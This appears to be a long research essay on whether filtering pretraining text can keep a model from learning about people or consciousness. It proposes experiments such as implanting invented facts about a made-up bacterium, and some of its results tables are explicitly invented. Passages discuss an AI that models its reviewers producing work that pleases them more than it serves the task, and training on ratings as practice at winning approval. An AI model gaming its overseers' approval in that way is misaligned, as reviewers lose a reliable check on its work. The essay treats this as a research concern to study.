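Google's counts for PaLM are lower. As *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models, reports, 41% of PaLM's training examples contained a form of "they", 30% a form of "he" and 14% a form of "she". Document length could explain part of the difference. If references to people fall at random among sentences, then

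share of documents with a reference = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of sentences that refer to a person and n is the number of sentences in a document. If only one sentence in 20 refers to a person, a page of 10 sentences has a 40% chance of containing such a reference, and a page of 50 sentences has a 92% chance. A filter that judges whole documents will therefore remove most long ones even when people hardly come up in them.

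Verbs for mental states are also common. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) counts certain verbs in The Pile, a large public training corpus. "Know" and "knows" occur 142 million times, "understand" and "understands" 32 million times, and "remember" and "remembers" 18 million times. "Is" occurs about 2.1 billion times, roughly 14 times as often as "know" and "knows" combined. In a training run of 119,000 updates, the three mental-state verbs would appear about 1,600 times per update on average, without counting past tenses. The experiments on factual learning treat one exposure every few updates as frequent, so a model would almost certainly learn how people use these verbs.

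### What a filter would remove

Filtering out every document with a form of "he", "she" or "they" would remove 75% of the Llama 2 documents. Adding "I" and "you" would bring the total to between 75% and 94%. Many of the remaining documents would name someone. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) found very little overlap between lines with a person's name and lines with "he" or "she" in film subtitles and European Parliament debates. The overlap is probably larger for whole documents, but a list of pronouns would still miss some names, as well as words such as "farmer" and "customers". A filter that caught every reference to a person would probably remove more than 90% of web documents, whereas the AI filter that Tice and colleagues used removed less than 10%.

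About 5.5% of the Llama 2 documents contained no pronouns. In a corpus of 410 million documents, that share would be about 23 million. At 1,200 tokens each, they would provide 27 billion tokens, which a developer would have to repeat about 18 times to fill a 500-billion-token training run. The actual total would be lower, since long documents are the most likely to contain a pronoun, and much of the text might be price lists and tables.

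Adding verbs to the list would cause other errors. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, sorts verbs by how often their subjects are human. The highest group includes "think", "wonder" and "forget", but also "sleep", "listen", "wait" and "read", which are common commands in computer programs. A filter that used all these verbs would remove a lot of code unrelated to people or minds.

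Token filtering would keep more text, but a placeholder doesn't hide a person very well. If a filter changes "she put the kettle on because she was cold" to "[blank] put the kettle on because [blank] was cold", the sentence still describes something that feels cold and acts to get warm. To hide this, the filter would also have to remove the verbs and the reason, leaving only the words "the kettle".

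### AI without models of humans

Some researchers have proposed building AI that knows little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that safety researchers put more effort into systems that don't use human models, meaning representations of what people want, think or do. Much of the field had instead been working on systems that learn what people value from their statements, behaviour and approval.

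One of their reasons is about checking a system's work. Suppose an advanced AI designs a transport network for a new city, and its reviewers like the designs. If the AI has no model of people, the reviewers' approval is fairly independent evidence that the designs are good. If it has a detailed model of what reviewers like, it may have produced designs that appeal to them more than they serve the city. The reviewers can't easily tell whether this has happened, because they are using their own judgement to check the designs.

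*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train the model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Hubinger judges each proposal on whether its training objective is safe, whether the model would adopt that objective, whether training is affordable, and whether the model would be useful enough to compete with other systems. STEM AI's weakness is probably usefulness, because it might design a better battery but couldn't advise a company on whether anyone would buy it.

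Neither proposal depends entirely on filtering text, since developers could train such a system on equations or simulations, but they would need filtering if they wanted it to learn from written science. Kumar and Garrabrant also recognise that avoiding human models is difficult even then, because a task can reveal something about the people who set it. A transport problem implies passengers, and even an abstract puzzle shows what its designer found interesting or hard. In filtering terms, such clues are implicit evidence about people.

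### Consciousness tests that need filtered text

Other proposals depend on filtering to keep a system from learning how people talk about their experience. Today's language models can describe feelings fluently because they were trained on billions of words by people who have feelings, so a model's claim to be conscious is weak evidence that it is. If a system trained without such talk still described experiences like ours, copying would be a less likely explanation.

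The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner propose a test of this kind in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*. At the easiest level, the examiner asks the AI whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self. Harder levels ask about minds that swap bodies or survive death, then about philosophical puzzles. At the hardest level, the examiner checks whether the AI invents a concept based on consciousness without help. The developers keep the AI "boxed in", without internet access or information about conscious experience and neuroscience. Schneider and Turner regard passing as sufficient evidence of consciousness but not as necessary, since an infant would fail.

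Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a simpler version in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). Teachers would talk to an AI about balls, castles and toys, perhaps for years, and mention their own experience only in the most superficial terms. Then someone would describe consciousness to it. If it replied that it had been feeling the same thing but hadn't known how to express it, Sutskever thinks the reply would be worth taking seriously. He said the experiment would have to wait for AI that learns quickly from much less data.

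People often shorten the idea to training a language model on text that never mentions consciousness and seeing what happens. Sam Altman attributed this version to Sutskever in an interview. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, objects that removing mentions of consciousness isn't enough, because mentions of thinking, understanding, reasoning and perception would have to go too, and what was left would hardly be human knowledge.

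Šekrst also reports an informal experiment with a question-answering model trained mainly on Wikipedia. Asked whether anyone survived the *Titanic*, the model gave a plain factual answer, which Šekrst contrasts with the fabrications of models trained on broader text. The experiment is weak evidence about filtering, because that kind of model can't write new text regardless of its training data, and because Wikipedia includes articles on consciousness.

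A filter for these tests could be too weak or too strict. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, point out that an AI must understand "survive" to answer a question about surviving the deletion of its program. It also needs words for any reaction it might have, such as fear or sadness. They call the right amount of knowledge an "epistemic sweet spot". An AI with that much knowledge could discuss a film about two people swapping jobs but would struggle with one about two people swapping bodies, unless it were conscious.

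The difficulty is easier to see with numbers. The strength of a pass as evidence is

strength = P(pass, if conscious) ÷ P(pass, if not conscious)

Suppose a conscious system with a suitable vocabulary would pass the test 60% of the time, and an unconscious one with no leaked information would pass 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is conscious by 60. If leaked mentions let an unconscious system pass 50% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If a stricter filter stops the leaks but leaves a conscious system with too few words to pass more than 2% of the time, a pass only doubles the odds.

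The imagined reply in Sutskever's version raises this problem because it uses the words "feeling" and "know". *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness*, a commentary on his proposal, asks how the AI learned them. If its teachers used these words about themselves, it could have learned from them how people describe experience. If they didn't, it couldn't have given that reply. The commentary adds that a system might answer ambivalently, recognising some of what people describe but not all of it, and it's unclear what anyone should conclude from that.

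Even a perfect filter wouldn't satisfy everyone. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". People who readily attribute consciousness to machines don't need it. Those who want it suspect that an AI could behave as if it were conscious while its internal processes produced no experience. If a filtered AI passes, some ordinary process inside it will explain each answer, such as linking deletion to death and death to sadness. Anyone who already doubted that such processes produce experience has little reason to change their mind after a pass. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* makes the same point about sceptics, comparing a pass in their eyes to mechanical theatre.

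In 2026, two people proposed to run the experiment anyway. *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness* estimates that computation for a model large enough to be informative, possibly one with a trillion parameters, would cost $3 million to $30 million, and that preparing the text would cost about another $1 million. An independent tester would try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter, and the proposers would publish both the filtered text and what they removed.

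Some researchers propose filtering discussions of consciousness out of a model's training text. They hope to learn why some models claim to be conscious when researchers suppress internal features linked to deception. The model may believe it is conscious and treat its usual denials as lies, or it may have learned from its training text that nearly everything that writes is conscious. The researchers expect a filtered model's answers to show which explanation is right. But the filter would leave millions of documents by writers who notice, want and regret things, so the model could still learn to associate writing with consciousness.

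A commenter on the proposal said they had already trained filtered models with about 3 billion parameters and planned to train some with 8 billion. They had spent about a month trying to make their filters more reliable, and were finding it difficult, because they feared someone would later find a document about consciousness in the training text. Another commenter suggested filtering out an unrelated concept, such as love, to see how readily a model reconstructs it. If a model reconstructed the concept of consciousness just as readily, the result would be better evidence about how models learn concepts than about experience. A sceptic replied that a thoroughly filtered model wouldn't understand the questions, and that a less thoroughly filtered one would only show what the filter had missed.

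### The author of every text

None of these proposals would remove all the implicit evidence about human minds, even if they missed no words, because what people write depends on what they believe and want. A model that can infer an author's beliefs and goals will predict the next word better, even when the text doesn't mention a person. No filter can remove this evidence without removing the text.

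In the simplest case, the model's best forecast averages over the kinds of author who might have written the page:

P(next word) = sum over author types of P(author type, given the text so far) × P(next word, given that type and the text so far)

Suppose half the pages about hydroponic lettuce come from sellers and half from safety inspectors. A page begins "Crisp, sweet lettuce all winter", which is ten times as likely to come from a seller as from an inspector. This opening raises the probability of a seller from 50% to 91%. If sellers follow it with "order today" 5% of the time and inspectors 0.01% of the time, a model that ignores the author gives the phrase a probability of 2.5%, for a loss of 3.7. A model that uses the opening to infer the author gives it 4.5%, for a loss of 3.1. Training favors the second model, even though the page never mentions a seller.

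Andreas (2022) develops this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He proposes that a model trained only to predict text comes to represent, roughly and incompletely, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text it is continuing. One of his examples is a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single internal value came to track whether the reviewer liked the product.

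Larger models can infer much more about an author. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments from real Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers could have inferred much of this too, given enough time, because people reveal where they live when they complain about a local junction. The result shows how much information about people remains in text that isn't meant to describe them. It doesn't show that a filtered model could make the same inferences, because these models had trained on unfiltered text full of facts about places and people.

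Simple statistics also carry traces of who wrote a text. *ROBBIE* reports that forms of "he" are 3.78 times as common as forms of "she" on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model trained on such text would learn something about which people the forum's users discuss, even if its training data contained no articles on the subject.

### Why predicting authors isn't the same as understanding them

The argument from authorship shows that training rewards a model for using clues about authors, but not that the model has to represent authors as people. In the lettuce example, a model could reach the lower loss by learning that "crisp" and "sweet" make "order today" more likely. It would then capture a difference between sellers and inspectors without representing what selling is for.

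The same goes for pronouns. A model can learn that "she" usually refers back to a woman, takes "is" rather than "are", and often appears near certain names. *MISGENDERED* (2023) tested models on newly coined pronouns, which are much rarer in training text than "he" and "she". The models predicted them best for names that people of any gender use and worst for names strongly associated with men or women. *MISGENDERED* takes this as a sign that models memorise which pronouns go with which names. Knowing these pairings helps a model complete a sentence, but it wouldn't help the model guess what anyone named Mary wants.

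Tests of false belief give a more direct comparison. In these tests, an object moves from one place to another, and the test-taker has to say where a character will think it is. The right answer depends on whether the character knows about the move. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared the answers of 41 openly available language models with those of people. What the character knew affected people's answers far more than it affected the models'.

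When the question used "thinks", both people and models were more likely to give a location that the character would have known was wrong. People often say "John thinks the shop is open" when they suspect it's closed, so the word hints at a mistake. The effect in people was in the middle of the range for the models. Statistics of word use could therefore explain how people respond to "thinks", but not how strongly they respond to what someone knows.

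This supports the reply to the argument from authorship, since the models had presumably read millions of passages about people with mistaken beliefs and still tracked such beliefs less well than people did. It doesn't show that text can't teach the skill. The comparison used the probabilities the models assigned to each location, and a more capable model that reasons before answering might do much better.

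### Four grades of knowledge

Knowledge of people can be divided into four grades, and a filter may prevent some but not others. At the lowest grade, a model uses words about people correctly. At the next, it knows common facts, such as that people forget appointments and resent being cheated. Above that, it can predict what a particular person will think or do. At the highest grade, it can choose what to say to change that person's mind or behaviour.

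| Grade | Example | Evidence that could teach it | What filtering could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "She forgot" needs someone who once knew | Almost any prose, including single clauses | Very little |
| Common facts | People hide mistakes when they fear punishment | Short mentions in many settings | Remove the less familiar facts |
| Prediction of individuals | This reviewer will reject a plan that looks expensive | Long records of one person, or general patterns plus details in a prompt | Weaken it, mostly by removing diaries, letters and fiction |
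| Influence over individuals | This reviewer will accept the plan if the cost comes last | Attempts to persuade people, with their results | Remove manuals and transcripts, but not lessons from later feedback |

The first grade is like the French that GPT-2 learned, in that it hardly matters which sentences remain after filtering. Common facts about people are probably as easy to learn from mentions as the fact that raw chicken can make you ill. For example, a sentence as short as "I told her it was my brother's fault" shows that people sometimes shift blame.

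Predicting an individual is harder because a model has to connect what someone has seen, what they want and how they behaved before, and mentions seldom give all of these together. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, each exposure helped least with sentences that combined several facts. Novels, diaries and long correspondence do follow one person over time, but most of them are dedicated to people, so a document filter would remove them. Long texts on other subjects provide some of the same evidence about the people who wrote them. Ten years of one programmer's code, for example, may show which shortcuts she takes when a deadline is close.

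A training filter can't keep out details about an individual that a user puts in the prompt. If a user pastes in a year of a colleague's emails and asks how he will react to a proposal, the model needs only general patterns of behaviour from its training. To prevent such a prediction, the filter would have to keep the model from learning those patterns, which belong to the easier grades.

To learn how to influence people, a model needs evidence of cause and effect. A passing remark like "He agreed once I offered to pay" includes both an attempt and its result, so a model could learn the most familiar tactics from mentions. It would need far more evidence to learn which of two subtle approaches works better on a cautious reviewer, because a passing remark rarely includes what else was tried or what would have happened otherwise. Sales manuals, negotiation transcripts and persuasion experiments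 contain more of this information, and a filter could find many of them.

But a model can also learn to influence people after pretraining. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, then train it to produce replies that get higher ratings, which gives it direct practice at winning approval. A developer who filtered every mention of people from the pretraining data and then trained the model on ratings would recreate much of the problem Kumar and Garrabrant describe, in a model that knew less.

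The proposals depend on different grades. Kumar and Garrabrant's check on the transport network still works if the AI knows the word "reviewer" and the fact that people dislike long waits, but it fails if the AI can predict what these reviewers will approve. Filtering might reduce that ability, so it is somewhat useful for this check even though it can't remove every mention. The consciousness tests demand much more of filtering, because a model that has only the lowest grade, and can use "feel", "seem" and "wonder" correctly, already has the vocabulary to imitate someone describing an experience.

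### Corpora with few people in them

Filtering would remove nearly all ordinary prose, so a developer might prefer to start with text that seldom refers to people. Computer code, scientific papers and formal mathematics are the obvious candidates, and STEM AI covers all three.

| Corpus | Explicit mentions of people | Traces that remain without them | Highest grade it would probably teach |
|---|---|---|---|
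| Scientific papers | Authors' names, "we", studies of volunteers | Which results the authors doubt or defend | Common facts, and some prediction of scientists |
| Code | Comments, messages to users, names such as "customer_age" | Time limits, undo functions, repeated confirmations | Common facts |
| Formal mathematics | Comments and theorems named after people | Which theorems people chose to prove, and in what steps | Hardly any facts about people |

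Scientific papers keep the most mentions of humans and minds. Most authors write "we", and much of biology and medicine is about human bodies. Removing those fields and every pronoun would still leave sentences such as "Surprisingly, the sample melted at 40 degrees", which implies that someone expected otherwise. Three pages of checks on one measurement suggest that a paper's authors expected readers to doubt it. A model could learn from many such papers what scientists find convincing. This is close to the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant want to withhold from a system whose work scientists will review.

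Code also contains evidence about people, because most programs are for people to use. A program may ask twice before deleting a file, hide a password as the user types it, or reject an age above 130. These features imply that users act hastily, keep secrets from those around them, and have limited lifespans. The features would remain even if a developer removed the comments and renamed every variable. The evidence would be harder for the model to use without words to connect it, as with the recipes that recommended separate knives. But the model could connect it later if someone supplied the words in a prompt.

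Formal mathematical proofs are written in a language that a program can check, so they don't need to persuade a reader. If a developer replaced the theorems' names with numbers and deleted the comments, the remaining evidence about people would be the choice of theorems and the size of the proof steps. If a program generated the theorems at random, most of that evidence would disappear too. A model trained only on such proofs would come closest to having no model of humans, but it couldn't read English, so an examiner couldn't ask it whether it felt anything.

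## Experiments that separate the two sources

Most filtering experiments on real text either removed passing mentions along with dedicated documents, or left in both the mentions and the dedicated documents the filter missed. To measure what a model learns from mentions, researchers would have to start with the same corpus and remove each source separately.

### Four models from one corpus

In a crossed design, researchers choose independently whether to keep the dedicated documents and whether to keep the incidental mentions. They then train one model on each of the four resulting corpora. The table shows invented results for multiple-choice questions on foodborne illness, where guessing would score 25%.

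| | Mentions kept | Mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated documents kept | 70% | 68% |
| Dedicated documents removed | 45% | 30% |

The left column shows that a perfect document filter lowers the score by 25 points. The bottom row shows that mentions by themselves raise it by 15 points. A researcher who compared only the two models in the top row would conclude that mentions add 2 points, because those models already learn from the documents most of what they could learn from mentions.

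In the right column, dedicated documents are worth 38 points by themselves. But the two sources together raise the score by only 40 points, from 30% to 70%, so part of what they teach must be the same:

overlap = (45 − 30) + (68 − 30) − (70 − 30) = 13 points

The model trained without either source still scores 5 points above guessing. It could have learned from implicit evidence or from text the filters missed, or it could be using clues in the answer options.

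The main threat to this design is that a document about the subject stays in the corpus meant to contain only mentions, because its effect would then count towards the 15 points. Researchers could drop every doubtful document, such as one in which 5% to 40% of the text is relevant, from all four corpora and then read a sample of the rest. They would also need to find mentions that a keyword search misses. *LMEnt* (2025) introduces pretraining text with labelled entity mentions, which give better estimates of how often a fact comes up than string matching does.

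### Replacing what was removed

Researchers should replace everything they remove with neutral text of the same length, so that all four models train on the same amount of text and the surviving mentions stay the same distance apart. Deleting a sentence can also leave the next one without a subject. On the hydroponics page, they could replace the sentence about salmonella with a 25-token sentence about how long lettuce keeps. They could replace a blog post about food poisoning with one of the same length about moving house, which keeps the amount of chatty prose the same.

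The replacement text must not teach the target subject either. In the last stage of training one of their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same but probably added passing mentions, since those documents contained listed terms. Briakou and colleagues replaced passages containing translations with other bilingual passages, which may teach some translation themselves. The drop they measured is therefore the difference between the effects of two kinds of bilingual text, which may be smaller than the full effect of the translations.

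Even a careful replacement could affect a model for reasons unrelated to the target subject, for example if the new sentences fit their pages badly. To test for this, researchers would train a fifth model after replacing the same number of random sentences about other subjects, and check whether scores on foodborne illness stayed the same.

Shao and colleagues' experiment on mixed-language documents came close to a crossed design. Parallel documents alone added 10.4 points to the average translation score, and documents that switched languages added 2.6. All the mixed documents together added 12.5, so their effects overlapped little. But the researchers removed and restored whole documents, and never removed a foreign phrase from an English page while keeping the rest.

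### The cost of retraining

Each of Shao and colleagues' models had 1.35 billion parameters and took about 6,144 hours of processor time to train on Nvidia A100 chips. Training four such models once each would take nearly 25,000 hours, and one run of each isn't enough, because a 2-point difference between two single runs could easily be noise. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same part of training with the same text in the same order and got different results, which they attribute to the way training is spread across many processors.

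Nadkarni and colleagues saved computation by rerunning only part of a model's training. They took partly trained versions of OLMo 2 and reran the next 150 to 500 updates. They chose facts that the original model had first learned during those updates, such as the capital of a country, and replaced the documents that might have taught those facts with unrelated ones. They ran each version five times.

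Replacing the documents that named both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but the models still scored 31 to 67 points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either half stopped the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the models does not explain the lower accuracy on the chosen facts.

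This suggests that models also learn from documents that name only half of a fact, or that they had already learned part of the fact before the stretch began. However, the stricter replacement changed between 17% and 44% of all documents, and Nadkarni and colleagues didn't distinguish documents about France from documents that mention it. Researchers could combine this method with the crossed design by sorting the matching documents into those two groups and replacing each group separately. They would learn what each source adds during a short stretch of training, but not over a whole run.

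### The same sentences in two places

In a real corpus, documents about a subject and passing mentions of it differ in content as well as placement. Researchers could isolate the effect of placement by inventing facts about a subject and putting the same sentences in documents about that subject and in documents about other things.

Suppose they invent a bacterium called Morvella and write 20 sentences about it, each 25 tokens long and each using its name. They also choose 20 pages on unrelated subjects and write a neutral sentence for each page. They then build two corpora:

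- In the gathered corpus, the 20 Morvella sentences form one short document, and each unrelated page contains its neutral sentence.
- In the scattered corpus, each unrelated page contains one Morvella sentence, and the 20 neutral sentences form the short document.

Both corpora contain exactly the same sentences, so any difference in what the models learn about Morvella comes from where the sentences are.

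Either model might learn more. In the gathered document, later facts about Morvella follow several earlier ones, so the model might link the facts to one another instead of to the name, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did when each person had only one biography. In the scattered corpus, the name is usually the only useful clue on the page. But the model could also link Morvella to lamps and lettuce, and no two facts about the bacterium would appear together.

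The two corpora also differ in timing. The model trains on the gathered sentences in a single update, whereas the scattered ones could be thousands of updates apart. Researchers could separate timing from placement with a third corpus in which all 20 unrelated pages appear in the same update. An update of 4.19 million tokens holds about 3,500 pages of average length, so the 20 pages would easily fit.

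They could then change one feature at a time:

| Feature | Settings to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | One document or 20 unrelated pages | The sentences and when they appear |
| Spacing | One exposure every 10, 100 or 1,000 updates | The number of exposures and the delay between the last one and the test |
| Wording | One sentence 20 times or 20 rewordings | The fact and the number of tokens |
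| Directness | "Morvella causes hiccups" or "he ate the Morvella figs and hiccuped all night" | Placement, spacing and length |

The spacing of exposures needs particular care, since a model forgets most quickly just after an exposure. Twenty exposures at intervals of 10 updates take 190 updates, while 20 at intervals of 1,000 take 19,000. Both series should end at the same update, because if they started together, the model would have much longer to forget the closely spaced series before the test. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) includes a small experiment with spaced exposures, in which one passage replaced an ordinary training example once every 20 updates.

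A single model can cover many settings if each has its own invented subjects. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) put groups of 500 book passages into one training run, repeating each group a set number of times between 1 and 128. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used 12 groups of 2,810 passages over the same range. It first discarded passages that a model trained only on web text had already memorised, and made sure the groups were equally easy to predict. Both studies tested memorisation of text, so they would not show whether a model could use a fact.

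*Hubble* (2025) is a closer precedent for inserting chosen information into a large corpus. It removed existing documents that matched its test passages, then added the passages to the pretraining data a set number of times. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which was small enough to avoid the general harm that repeated text can cause. But *Hubble* placed every passage between two documents, with markers separating it from both. Placing single sentences inside the neighbouring documents instead would produce the scattered corpus.

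### What synthetic documents show

Researchers already insert invented information into models through synthetic document fine-tuning, which Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes as fine-tuning on generated documents that refer to a chosen fact. The fact is often false, so that researchers can tell whether the model learned it from the new text. These studies vary how directly and how often documents state the fact, but most of the text they test is about the fact rather than mentioning it in passing. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), for example, used generated news articles, textbook passages and scripts, selected partly by how closely they kept to the topic, so a page on another subject that mentioned the fact once would probably have been excluded.

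*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives the most useful results on directness. The researchers started with poor documents that supported a false fact only vaguely and sometimes contradicted its background story, then had Claude revise one feature at a time. Stating the fact more clearly and directly greatly increased the trained model's belief in it, as did removing the contradictions. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect, and naming well-known people and institutions had none on the main measures. If mentions work the same way, a sentence that states a fact outright should teach a model far more than one that hints at it, whoever wrote it.

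Models usually began to accept a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible facts took more. With the same amount of training, repeating 2,000 documents established plausible facts as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one very implausible fact, however, the repetition lowered measured belief from 80% to 50%.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of instruction to generate them barely changed the models' answers to direct questions about the fact, but greatly improved their performance on tests of how well they had connected the fact to other knowledge. A test of passing mentions that asked only "What does Morvella cause?" could therefore miss much of the benefit of varied contexts.

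These token counts probably don't apply to filtered pretraining. A false fact conflicts with what the model already knows, while a fact about a filtered subject may not. On the other hand, fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one fact is much more concentrated than training on occasional mentions among billions of other tokens. The same tools could easily produce the missing comparison, because a model that can write a textbook passage about a false fact can also write a recipe that mentions it once.

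### An exchange rate between mentions and documents

An exchange rate expresses the result in terms a developer can use. Suppose that a model trained on 50 million tokens of mentions and no dedicated documents has the same loss on a test as a model trained on 10 million tokens from dedicated documents and no mentions. Then

exchange rate = dedicated tokens ÷ mention tokens with the same effect = 10 million ÷ 50 million = 0.2

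Each mention token is equivalent to 0.2 of a dedicated token. The 10 million is the equivalent exposure, which Shilov and colleagues measured for unlabelled Spanish stories.

Researchers would read that figure off a curve of loss against dedicated tokens, as in the Spanish experiment. Suppose 3 million dedicated tokens give a loss of 3.20 and 30 million give 2.80. If the loss falls by the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles, a loss of 2.99 corresponds to about 10 million tokens. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of interpolation between unfiltered models to calculate their slowdowns.

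A developer could use the rate to decide what to fix. In the earlier example of a filter with 98% recall, the missed documents and the mentions each came to about 2.4 million tokens. At a rate of 0.2, the mentions are equivalent to only 480,000 tokens from dedicated documents, so catching the missed documents would help five times as much as removing the mentions.

But a rate measured at one amount can be badly wrong at another, as these invented figures show:

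| Mention tokens | Dedicated tokens with the same effect | Average rate | Rate for the tokens added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 million | 0.4 | – |
| 50 million | 10 million | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 500 million | 20 million | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The rate falls here because later mentions mostly repeat facts the model has already learned, while additional dedicated documents keep adding new ones. A developer who cut the mentions from 500 million tokens to 50 million would remove 90% of them but only half the equivalent exposure. The rate could also be close to zero when there are very few mentions, if the model forgets each one before the next appears.

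Model size could also change the rate. Briakou and colleagues' translation results suggest that weak evidence matters relatively more in larger models. They tested translation from English into French, German, Spanish and Italian, with five examples in the prompt. Removing passages with translations lowered their 1-billion-parameter model's score by 12.2 points, and removing the remaining bilingual passages lowered it by a further 2.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the drops were 3.0 and 4.0 points. Removing the weaker evidence therefore had about a quarter of the effect of removing translations in the smaller model, but a larger effect than removing translations in the larger one. The comparison is rough because they didn't match the amounts of the two kinds of text, but it is a good reason to measure the rate at several sizes before applying it to a much larger model.

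### Choosing what to measure

Loss on text that the model hasn't trained on is the most sensitive measure, and it works on models too small to answer questions. But it also depends on how well the model knows the text's style and vocabulary. In the crossed design, the model trained without documents or mentions may never have seen the word "salmonella", so its loss would be high even on a sentence whose meaning it could have inferred. Shilov and colleagues addressed a similar problem by correcting their models' outputs. They also looked at the losses on individual tokens and found that removing biology had made many tokens moderately harder to predict, rather than making a few extremely hard to predict.

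Multiple-choice questions avoid the vocabulary problem, but only if models can't guess the answers from their form. After O'Brien and colleagues discarded the guessable questions from their biology test, 868 remained. Their stricter version, in which the model rates each answer separately, had 1,076 questions.

Even then, a higher score may not mean more knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false text about dangerous biology, the models' scores on questions about the subject often rose. The researchers suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. With the invented-fact design, researchers could check for this directly by training another model on sentences that state the wrong facts about Morvella. Any improvement on the original questions could not come from learning the right facts.

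Open-ended questions test whether a model can produce a fact without being shown it. They can also test whether it can apply the fact, for example when the question is what to serve at a picnic if the figs may carry Morvella. Anthropic's tests for implanted facts include questions several steps removed from the fact, and arguments in which a second model tries to persuade the first that the fact is false. A model that learned a fact from passing mentions might answer a direct question correctly but fail these tests.

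A model may also have learned something that it can't yet express. To detect this, researchers can train each model on a little dedicated text and measure how quickly it catches up with an unfiltered model. If a model learned part of the subject from mentions, it should need less of this text than a model trained without them. Shilov and colleagues used this test on a model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after ordinary training. It regained the unfiltered model's loss after 13 million biology tokens, compared with 85 million for a model trained without most biology articles, so it had evidently kept some of the suppressed knowledge. However, a model can catch up in loss without relearning the subject. Glarou and Jaggi found that their models relearned the style of medical papers but not the medicine, so researchers should measure how much text a model needs before it can answer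 questions.

A single test at the end of training can mislead because models keep gaining and losing facts. In *LMEnt*, over 20,000 updates, a model lost about 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and gained about 8% of those that appeared at most 10 times. Averaging scores over several checkpoints from late in each model's training would give a steadier result.

### Estimating influence without retraining

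Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often try to trace an existing model's knowledge to its source. The simplest method is to count relevant passages in the training text. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that a model translated words correctly more often if they had appeared near their translations in its training text. But common words are more likely to appear near their translations and are also easier to learn, so counting can't show which text the model learned from.

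Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to search for indirect evidence of grammar, avoid training the model again. For a test measure f, such as the loss on a question about salmonella, the basic formula is:

change in f if sentence i is removed ≈ (1 ÷ N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ measures how the loss on sentence i changes with each parameter, and q measures the same for f. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the sentence also lowers the loss on the question. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters, and its inverse adjusts for some parameters being able to move more freely than others. In a model with 67 million parameters, H would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, so researchers must approximate it.

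To compare the two sources, a researcher could add up the scores of all the dedicated documents and, separately, those of all the mentions. Each token would need its own score, since a page's total would combine the salmonella sentence with everything about lamps. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work that calculated influence for each token and found that it varied a great deal within a single document.

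Adding up the scores can seriously understate what the mentions teach. If 1,000 mentions state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score, even though removing all 1,000 could erase the fact. The formula is also reliable only when the training loss has a simple bowl shape with one lowest point, which isn't true of language models. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret a score as the model's sensitivity to a sentence, not as a prediction of what retraining would do.

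The retraining tests supported the rankings. Removing the sentences chosen for a grammatical skill lowered accuracy on that skill by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 points when the removed sentences had been chosen for a different skill. This is good evidence that influence functions can find groups of sentences that affect a skill, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate enough to divide credit between two sources. The models were also small, and the tests covered only grammar.

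Fact tracing is the search for the training documents that taught a model a particular fact, often with a search engine. Nadkarni and colleagues tested two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a question, giving more weight to rare words, and DPR compares numerical representations of meaning. The researchers replaced the documents each method ranked highly and reran that part of training. The table shows accuracy on questions the original models had just learned to answer.

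| Model and test | Original text | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion parameters, SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

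Both methods found documents that mattered, and matching words worked better than matching meaning. But the models still answered many of the questions without those documents, so search alone would miss much of what a model learned from. It may be especially likely to miss mentions, because BM25 gives a lower score to a long page that uses a word once than to a short one that uses it repeatedly. A developer who traced a model's knowledge of salmonella this way might find mostly medical pages and wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing from mentions.

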